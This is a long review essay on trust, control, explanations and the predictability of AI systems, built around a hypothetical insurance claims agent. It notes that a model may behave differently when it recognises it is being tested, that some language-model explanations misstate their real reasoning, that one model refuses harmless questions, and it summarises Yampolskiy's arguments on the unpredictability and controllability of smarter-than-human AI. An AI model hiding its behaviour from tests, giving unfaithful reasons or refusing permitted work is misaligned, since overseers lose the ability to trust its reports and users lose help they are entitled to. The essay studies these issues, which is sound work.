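Organisational researchers have argued for decades about whether trust replaces control or accompanies it. *Trust and Control Interrelations* (Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, 2007) reviews the dispute. Control here means managerial control, which can be formal, through rules, targets and monitoring, or social, through shared norms and values.

Researchers who see trust and control as substitutes argue first that trust saves money, since a firm that trusts its partner can write a shorter contract and send fewer inspectors. In a 2003 study of work teams, Costa found that members who trusted one another cooperated more and monitored their colleagues less. Strict rules may also damage trust, because they take away people's freedom to decide what works best.

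Other researchers see control and trust as complements. Clear rules and measures give people a track record by which to judge each other. Laws make dealings between firms more predictable, and written arrangements remain in place when the people who trusted each other change jobs. In another 2003 study, Bijlsma-Frankema and Van de Bunt found that employees trusted managers more if the managers monitored them.

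Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema find no consistent evidence that trust and formal control replace each other. The relationship may depend partly on the type of control. In a study of long-term supply agreements between Turkish pharmacies and drug warehouses, Şengün and Wasti found support for the idea that formal control works against trust while social control complements it. The subject was still unsettled 16 years later, when *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations* (Lumineau, Long and colleagues, 2023) set out an agenda that included who the actors are and how control and trust change over time.

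Some of these findings apply to AI better than others. The argument that checking takes time applies to agents as it does to colleagues. The operators in Muir and Moray's study, like the team members in Costa's, monitored less where they trusted more. The argument from track records may apply even more strongly to AI than to people, because a developer can run an agent through thousands of test cases before anyone relies on it. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

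The argument that rules damage trust applies poorly to AI systems. An employee may resent an inspection and work less willingly afterwards, but there is little reason to expect this of software that reads receipts. The people who work with the software can still resent the inspection. If the insurer audits the agent by recording how long each handler takes to review its decisions, the handlers may stop trusting the insurer.

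People also think about machines and colleagues differently when they delegate. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, although the same controller ran the pump both times. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy delegated more to the supposed person. This belief made no difference when they delegated to the machine, and their decisions then depended more on how much they trusted it. The experimenters suggested that people may feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep it all when the partner is a machine. If so, a manager has more reason to want control over an AI agent than over an employee, because he expects to take all the blame.

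### Trust in whom?

Asking who trusts whom resolves part of the dispute. In Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema's review, Ferrin and colleagues argue that a person's own monitoring and trust are substitutes, whereas monitoring by others can either replace that person's trust or support it, depending on the context and on how people experience the monitoring. Lee and See distinguish trust in a supervisor, which depends on ability, integrity and benevolence, from trust in an organisation, which depends on whether people feel it supports them and treats them fairly. A weekly audit of the claims agent can therefore have several effects at once.

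| Who trusts | Whom or what | What the audit does |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | The agent, for the claims under audit | Takes the place of trust |
| The manager | The agent, for later claims | Supplies evidence that may raise or lower trust |
| A claimant | The insurer | Gives her a reason for trust, if she hears of it and believes in the auditors |
| A handler | The manager | Raises or lowers trust, depending on whether he uses the results to help her or to blame her |
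| The insurer | The developer | Reduces the need to take the developer's word about the agent |

Someone who looked only at the manager and the audited claims would call trust and control substitutes, while someone who interviewed claimants might call them complements, and both could be right. Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between trust in a party and trust in the whole arrangement also allows for both views.

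Asking who is trusted also weakens the claim that people can trust well *only* what they can understand, predict and influence. As Lee and See note, people trust engineers because of the training and regulation behind the profession, usually without knowing how able a particular engineer is. A driver crossing a bridge can't inspect its welds or direct its builders, but her trust can still be well placed because other people can do both and have reasons to do them properly. Her trust is mostly in the institution. Similarly, a claimant can have good grounds to trust an insurer's decisions without understanding the agent, as long as somebody at the insurer can tell when it fails and put things right.

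There is still disagreement about what one person's trust in one system is based on. When the manager cuts back his checks on the agent, he may have learned enough to trust it without them, or his trust may always have been partly in the checks.

An experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan, which Lee and See cite, supports the second reading for trust between people. Trust fell substantially when binding contracts that had defined the participants' roles were removed. One natural explanation is that people had credited the good behaviour to the contracts and so had learned little about each other.

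With an AI agent, the manager can make the opposite mistake and credit the agent for reliability that comes from the controls. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and reviewers correct 80 of them. A manager who looks only at the final results sees an error rate of 2%. If he dismisses the reviewers because the agent seems so reliable, the rate rises to 10%. If he had counted the reviewers' corrections, he would have known the agent's own error rate before dismissing them.

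## Does understanding an AI system lead to calibrated trust?

If calibrated trust depends on control, people who understand an AI system better should rely on it where it does well and not where it does badly. Developers usually try to provide this understanding through explanations, such as a list of the factors behind a decision, the steps of a calculation or a few sentences of reasons. Researchers have tested many explanations, and how well one seems to work depends heavily on what they measured.

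### Three effects of an explanation

An explanation can change how much a person trusts a system, how well they can predict its behavior, and whether they accept its right advice and reject its wrong advice. It can have one of these effects without the others. Suppose, for example, that the claims agent only recommends decisions and the handler makes them. Of 100 recommendations, 80 are right. The handler makes an error whenever she rejects a right recommendation or accepts a wrong one.

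| Handler | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 64 | 6 | 70 | 78 |
| After persuasive explanations | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| After explanations that expose errors | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

After the persuasive explanations, the handler accepts 18 more recommendations and would probably say that she trusts the agent more. But only eight of those recommendations are right and ten are wrong, so she makes two fewer right decisions overall. The damage is greater if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. If it does three times as much, the total harm from her errors rises from 34 units to 56.

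She would have made more right decisions by accepting all the advice than she did before or after the persuasive explanations. Her own judgement, with or without an explanation, is worth using only if she can tell good advice from bad well enough to get more than 80 decisions right.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Researchers can measure it with two numbers from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Sensitivity is

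*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Before the explanations, the handler accepts 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, so her sensitivity is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4. After the persuasive explanations the shares are 90% and 80%, and her sensitivity drops to about 0.4. The other number, bias, is minus half the sum of the two *z* values. It moves from about −0.2 to −1.1, and a more negative figure means a stronger leaning towards acceptance. The explanations have made her keener to agree and worse at knowing when to.

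Even these measures can count a decision as influenced by an AI system when the person would have made it anyway. If the handler would have approved 60 of the 64 claims without advice, the agent changed only four of those decisions. Many experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 used this order at least some of the time.

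For numerical judgements, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between her first estimate and the advice. If a handler first puts a repair at 400 euros, sees the agent's figure of 600 and settles on 550, the weight is 150/200, or 0.75. This measures how much the agent influenced her, but whether the influence improved her estimate depends on what the repair actually cost.

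Raees and Papangelis found no consistent benefit from the explanations and other aids that researchers had tried. Seven studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the reviewed studies used novices, so people with years of experience in the task might do better.

### How much explanations raise trust

On average, people trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mainly of AI that doesn't generate text or images, and found a correlation of about 0.19, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. They call the relationship "moderate" in their summary, but "weak", the word they use in their results, is more accurate.

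The studies behind this average also disagree a lot. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation in results comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. One reason may be that an explanation can both raise and lower trust. Yu and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, asked 235 people with work experience to imagine a workplace where an AI system made the main decisions. When the system disclosed its reasons and process, people thought it more effective, which raised their trust, but they also felt more uncomfortable with it, which lowered it. Participants were reacting to a written scenario, so the study can't show which effect would be stronger after a month of working with the system.

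Trust can also depend on things outside any explanation of the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it did little to change their views. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had made it.

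A correlation between explainability and trust can't show whether the trust was deserved. A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust, as it did for Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist when he saw that the AI had focused on areas outside the lesion. If half the systems in a set of studies deserved more trust and half deserved less, perfect explanations could have an average effect of zero on trust.

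### A model that people could predict but not correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known warning against relying on intuition about explanations. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some saw a "clear" model, which showed how much it added for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Others saw a black box that gave only a price. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight. For almost every apartment, all the versions gave the same price, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the model's presentation.

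Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed best, so seeing how the model worked helped them predict it. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than other participants' were. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model was better than they were.

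All participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom without accounting for the odd layout, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than those with the black box, even though the figure might have helped them spot the problem. Repeating the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups followed the model about equally closely.

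Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people paid so much attention to the model's numbers that they overlooked the apartment's unusual features. Two further experiments support this. When participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared.

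Predicting a system's output is a different task from predicting its errors. A person who knows a pricing model's arithmetic can predict its price for an unusual apartment, but to recognise that the price is wrong, she must also know something about apartments and think of it at the right moment. Similarly, a handler who knows that an agent refuses every claim without a receipt can predict its refusals perfectly. She can recognise a wrongful refusal only if she also knows that the policy accepts bank statements.

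### Showing the reasoning and showing the confidence

Explanations have worked better in some tasks that resemble controlling machines. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect it, how much each of these factors mattered for the mission, and conditions such as rain along the route. An automated adviser recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

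In half the missions, the adviser showed only how it had weighed the three criteria. In the other half, it also showed its calculations, including which conditions it had included and what it had added or subtracted for each. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so an attentive student could find the mistake. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%.

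The last column below gives the number of right decisions per 100 missions that follows from the average rates.

| What students saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Trust (1 to 5) | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 85% | 72% | 2.3 | 81.8 |
| Weights and calculations | 91% | 73% | 2.6 | 86.5 |
| Weights, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 2.5 | 83.3 |
| Weights and calculations, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.6 | 86.5 |

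The calculations improved three to five decisions in every hundred. Students also found the work less demanding and, if they saw no confidence labels, decided about a second faster. Almost all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice more often. Students caught about the same share of the adviser's mistakes as before, even though the chart now showed those mistakes. They may have used the chart mainly to avoid doing the arithmetic.

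Other research has found that transparency can help people catch mistakes. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. People whose trust was based on seeing how the swarm worked rejected more of its wrong recommendations, while those whose trust was based on its reliability relied on it more and rejected fewer recommendations overall.

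The confidence labels in Tatasciore's experiment made no overall difference, although students paid attention to them. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

The study's design left little room for the confidence labels to improve students' decisions. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right 60% of the time, so a student who knew nothing else should still have accepted it. She could use the label to decide which advice to check more carefully, but she then had to find the mistake herself. A label of 30% would have been far more useful, because she could have improved her decisions by doing the opposite. But an adviser with only two options would never give such a label, because it would recommend the other vehicle instead.

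### Explanations that language models write

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how such explanations affect decisions. The 320 participants, recruited online, predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of each case and a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model whose predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants got no explanation. The others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

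Participants who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but they were no more accurate. Extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less, perhaps because people found them overdone. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. The persuasive explanations in the claims office showed the same pattern, but more strongly. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at sensing when to doubt it, and those who also read explanations were worse at this.

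The persuasive explanations may also have made people less likely to outperform the AI. About 30% of the people who saw only predictions or neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive ones, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o gave its prediction before its reasons, so its explanation supported an answer it had already given. The explanation also used facts that participants could already see. An agent's good reasons for refusing a claim are little help to a handler deciding whether to refuse it if the agent would have written equally good reasons for approving it.

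These results fit earlier research. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that people typically don't make better decisions with an AI's prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. They also describe work by Martens and colleagues, who had a language model turn technical explanations into stories. About nine in ten general users found the stories more convincing, and users understood the AI's reasoning much better, but the stories didn't change how often they agreed with its decisions. Explanations did improve decisions in some experiments, such as one on mushroom picking, so their effect apparently depends on the task.

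### Whether stated reasons show what drives an answer

The explanations discussed so far might have failed because people used them badly, but explanations might also fail because they are false. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve their goals. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it can raise people's trust without giving them any true information about the system.

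Researchers can't read a language model's reasons directly from its billions of internal numbers, so they test the faithfulness of its explanations indirectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age. An observer who believes this explanation can predict the model's answer for a patient who is younger but otherwise the same.

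They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Five other AI models acted as observers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The measure of success was

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%. Observers also benefited more from a model's explanation of its own answer than from another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of their own workings that outsiders lack.

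But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The car hit the men both times, so GPT-5.2 can't have been following its stated principle.

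When models predicted people's incomes, explanations misled observers more often if the paired cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. The misleading explanations seem to come more from the models' trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts than from an effort to hide prejudice.

Both people and AI observers can benefit from these explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict how a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) would answer a follow-up question, rather than give their own answer. Explanations made the participants more accurate. They also raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15, though the stronger judge was already more accurate without explanations. Step-by-step reasoning helped no more than a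 justification written after the answer.

A language model's stated reasons therefore help predict what it will do next, though some are badly wrong. The handler can use them to guess whether a bank statement would change a refusal, then submit one to check. However, the stated reasons don't establish that the refusal was right. A model that explained a foolish rule accurately and followed it every time would get a perfect score on Mayne's test.

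### Whether trust needs explainability at all

These experiments concern whether explanations are enough for calibrated trust. *Trust, Explainability and AI* (Baron, 2025) argues that explanations are not necessary for trust, at least not for any kind that suits AI.

His argument starts with reliance. He explains in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone, that doctors can measure how accurate a diagnostic system is, and whether it stays accurate for patients in other countries, without knowing how it works. He imagines someone who finds an alien device that recommends recipes. If its recipes keep turning out well, it is reasonable to rely on it, even if nobody could ever explain how it works.

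Moderate kinds of trust go beyond reliance. A person may adopt an unquestioning attitude, using the system without constantly wondering whether she should. She may also give it authority to decide for her, as she might give a lawyer power of attorney, and expect it to work as its makers said it would. Baron thinks a good record can justify these kinds of trust too.

Stronger kinds of trust involve an expectation of goodwill or moral commitment. For example, someone who trusts a friend to feed her cat may expect the friend to care about having been asked. This kind of trust requires some understanding of why the friend acts, so Baron accepts that explainability is plausibly necessary for it. But he thinks it would be a mistake to trust today's AI systems in this way, because they have no minds capable of goodwill. On his view, explainability is therefore necessary only for kinds of trust that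 nobody should have in AI.

Ning Fan replied that such systems are too opaque to be objects of trust. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson 2025) defends Baron, whose claim is limited to systems for which people have sound evidence from past performance. This evidence is harder for the insurer to get than for the owner of the alien device, who finds out at dinner whether the recipe was any good. If a claimant doesn't appeal a wrongful refusal, the insurer may never find out about it. But the insurer could have experts decide a random sample of claims afresh, and they wouldn't need to know how the agent works. The evidence can therefore be expensive to get, but that doesn't refute Baron's conclusion.

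A change of conditions is a harder problem. A program that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs can have a good record as long as only the wolves appear in snow. Testing it on photographs of huskies in snow would expose the fault without any explanation, but somebody has to think of that test, and explanations can suggest which tests to run. Baron would call explanations helpful here rather than necessary. Strictly speaking, he is right, but the difference may not matter much to an organisation that must decide soon whether to use a system.

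His argument also has little bearing on individual decisions. A record of 80 right recommendations in 100 can justify accepting the agent's advice in general, but it doesn't show the handler which 20 to reject. If she relies on the record alone, she gets 80 decisions right, while the handler whose explanations expose errors gets 88. To do better, she needs information that differs from case to case. She can get it from an explanation, but also from separate records for food and water claims or from looking at the photographs herself, so even finely calibrated trust doesn't strictly require an explanation of the agent.

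People may need explanations for reasons other than trust. Baron gives the example of someone who receives a demand for money from Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency. If officials can say only that an AI system worked out the debt, she has no way to challenge it. He also points out that the designers and officials behind a system *can* show goodwill, so people can trust them in the stronger sense. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) likewise recommends making the whole social and technical setting of AI worthy of trust, not only the system. For a claimant, that setting includes a refusal letter with reasons that she can check against her policy, which even a high accuracy rate for the agent wouldn't let her do.

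## Can people predict AI systems they do not understand?

Baron holds that a good record can justify relying on an unexplained system. This is true only if people can use the record to predict what the system will do next. They often predict from past behavior, as when a driver expects her car to start because it started yesterday, even if she doesn't know how the engine works.

### Predicting success instead of outputs

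*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a field of research devoted to predicting the validity indicators of AI systems, its term for measurable results such as correctness, safety, fairness and response time. The field would not aim to foresee everything a system will produce, because that would often defeat the purpose of using the system. For example, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may want the wording to surprise it, but it also wants to know beforehand whether the speech will be inoffensive and sell the product.

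AI systems that succeed equally often can differ in how easily people can predict when they will succeed. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of trips. One often fails on winding roads and another in fog, while no simple rule can predict when two of the others will fail. A passenger is better off with the car that often fails in fog than with one that fails unpredictably, because she can stay at home on foggy days. A system's *validity envelope* is the set of conditions in which people can expect it to work. Even a system with serious faults can be useful to people who know its envelope and use it only in those conditions.

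The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the average error of the best available predictor. One measure of this error is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose again that the claims agent decides 97% of food claims and 62% of water claims correctly, and that 80% of claims are about food. A handler who gives every decision a 90% chance of being right has an average score of 0.090. If she predicts 97% for food and 62% for water, her score improves to 0.070, even though she knows only that the type of claim matters and nothing about how the agent works.

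An agent that always fails is perfectly predictable, so a system can score well on predictability and still perform badly. Organisations therefore have to weigh predictability against performance.

### Who makes the prediction

A person, the system itself, or a separate program trained on test results can predict how an AI system will perform. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a program that predicted when versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would fail to reformat data correctly. Rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of accepted tasks that GPT-3 did correctly rose from 55% to 69%.

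Language models are less reliable when people ask them directly how well they will do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

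A model's internal activity may be more informative than its answer to such a question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a simple statistical method can predict whether a model will solve a mathematics or coding problem from its internal activity before it begins to answer. Problems that are hard for the model differ systematically from those people judge to be hard. A claims handler can't inspect this activity, but a developer might use it to flag decisions for her to check.

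### What a clean record shows

Suppose the insurer's experts decide 300 randomly chosen claims afresh and agree with the agent every time. This is strong evidence that the agent is good, but it doesn't show that the agent never errs. If its true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* decisions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

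(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean claims, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. An agent that gets 1% of claims wrong would produce 300 clean claims in a row about 5% of the time. If the agent decides 100,000 claims a year, it could make up to about 1,000 wrong decisions a year and still be consistent with this record. The insurer would need 3,000 clean claims to lower the bound to 0.1%.

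The bound applies to the whole mix of claims, not to each type. If only 60 of the 300 claims were about water damage, the bound for water claims is 3/60, or 5%. The bound also depends on the experts recognising every error. If they notice only half, the bound for 300 claims with no errors found is about 2%.

Testers can also easily overlook whether their test cases are independent. If all 300 claims came from one calm week with up-to-date outage records, the insurer has tested the agent many times under one set of conditions, but not with late records.

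### When the cases or the system change

An agent can become less accurate without any change to its software if the mix of cases it handles changes. Suppose an insurer's agent gets 0.5% of ordinary claims wrong but 20% of claims with late outage records. If 1% of claims have late records in a normal week, its overall error rate is about 0.7%. If a storm raises that share to 50%, the error rate rises to about 10%. The insurer's record from normal weeks was accurate, but only for the mix of claims in those weeks.

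An update from the developer causes a similar problem, because the clean decisions all came from the earlier version. The insurer could ask the developer to stop updating the agent, but the claims would still change. Dishonest claimants, for example, may learn which stories the agent accepts and send more of them.

A small change in the task can affect how well a model performs. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same data. An insurer whose agent is good at predicting which claims are fraudulent can't assume that it will also be good at predicting which claimants will appeal, even if it uses the same files, so the insurer has to test each task separately.

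*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which this unevenness gives people a reason to learn where a system works. But people who use a system only for tasks they already consider safe may never discover that a new version has improved at other tasks.

Tests also predict less if a model can recognise them, because it may behave differently when it takes itself to be doing real work.

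### Right once and right every time

A system can have a high average score without getting the same task right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers put each question to each model six times. They then calculated how often the model would answer correctly on one try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

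The last column below shows what that second figure would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
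| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try but by 29 points when every answer has to be right. The gap was bound to widen somewhat, because one failure in 16 is enough to fail a family. Part of Opus 5.5's shortfall comes from refusing harmless questions.

The models still did much better than the figures in the last column, because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from those it got right only some of the time. Consistent errors are easier to find when building a track record. If an agent always misreads a certain receipt, one test with that receipt exposes the fault, and the insurer can send such receipts to a person. If the agent misreads it one time in six, a single test will miss the fault 83% of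 the time.

People can't reliably predict whether a model will fail a question by testing it on a close variant. Kelly and colleagues tested models on families of four similar questions and found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them on just one question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the other three variants caused few errors.

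The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, so these figures don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. But the results are a reason for caution about agents that read photographs, since mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

### How well people predict AI

People usually predict what a system will do from impressions they form by watching it for a while, not from carefully kept records. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested such impressions with 119 students in Zurich, using a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, the students watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by an AI and by a human player, and guessed whether each landing would succeed. The researchers had chosen the recordings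 so that the AI and the human each succeeded 60% of the time.

The students guessed correctly for about 67% of the human player's landings and about 58% of the AI's. The gap was similar whether or not they knew who was flying, so the label "AI" didn't cause it. The human player usually steadied the ship above the target and then descended. The AI tended to land outside the flags and slide the ship along the ground, which the students probably found harder to judge.

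The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. An organisation's best claims handlers may therefore not be the best judges of its AI agent.

A student who guessed "success" every time would have been right for 60% of the AI's landings, slightly more than the students got right by watching. The students got no feedback, so they couldn't have learned the success rate, and the result doesn't show that people can't learn to predict an AI. In this case, though, knowing the AI's track record would have let them predict its landings at least as well as their impressions did.

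People also have to guess how a system will do on tasks they haven't seen it attempt. In an early study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to another question and let them revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

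A more capable model can lead to worse results if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may give it all three kinds. If there are equal numbers of each, it gets a third of them wrong. The weaker model makes no mistakes if the user gives it only arithmetic.

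The researchers then used the judgements to estimate how well people's expectations would match eight models of the time. GPT-4 matched best when mistakes mattered little but worst when a user needed to be 99% sure of a right answer, though the difference was small (a score of 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model). All eight models are now far behind the best ones, and the participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates. Even so, a model can improve on every question and still become riskier to use if people's expectations rise faster.

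Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that one reason people mispredict AI is that they assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. In their experiments, ChatGPT's success on school mathematics problems was unrelated to how hard people found them, but participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones.

In a later version of the experiment, participants gave each of 60 problems to either a person or ChatGPT, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to ChatGPT, which would get 72% right on average. But 34% of participants ended up giving everything to ChatGPT when the researchers presented it in a humanlike way, with a name and a typewriter effect. Only 15%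 did so when the researchers called it a "black box". Telling people that they didn't understand the system seems to have helped them learn from its record.

Familiarity with AI may also help people predict it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI less after seeing more errors. In an exploratory analysis, whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks affected use mainly among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI.

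How hard people find a question is still an unreliable guide to whether the latest models will get it right. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do well on the kinds of question people got wrong most often. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and were good at counting objects, where the models were weak. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, however, cites research on earlier models in which human ratings of difficulty predicted errors well, though people made poor use of those ratings. The two sets of questions were very different, and Kelly's team had selected its questions to make models fail. An organisation should therefore check whether difficulty for people predicts model errors in its own work before handlers use it to decide what to review.

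People can predict some complex systems well. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 methods, without explaining the method. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the method would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time if the method followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as they would. Otherwise they were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

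Technical simplicity made little difference to how well people could predict a system. They could predict a large language model that ranked posts by writing quality, but not a simple count of first-person pronouns, presumably because most of them didn't think of ranking posts that way. Participants could predict well without knowing how a language model works, but they usually had to recognise the criterion used to rank the posts, which is a modest kind of understanding.

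People could predict a ranking partly because it agreed with their own judgement, which limits how far the finding applies to AI agents. If the claims agent is useful because it notices signs of fraud that handlers miss, handlers will have trouble predicting it in the cases where it helps most. They will also have trouble predicting its mistakes, because if they expect the agent to judge as they do, they will expect it to be right.

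### Predicting a more intelligent system

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than any person, even if they know its goals. He reasons that anyone who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions themselves, and so would be as intelligent as the system. This contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent than any person. He uses the same proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

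Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that a person can't predict every decision a more intelligent system makes. But some decisions are still predictable. A beginner at chess, for example, can often see that a champion is about to take an undefended queen. The argument also leaves out speed. Someone who needs a year to work out what a system decides in a second could make the same decisions without being as intelligent. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

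The usual answer is that people can predict that a chess engine will win without predicting its moves. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, didn't know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy discusses this example and quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes a balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. As an engine gets stronger, a weaker player finds its moves harder to predict but the result easier to predict.

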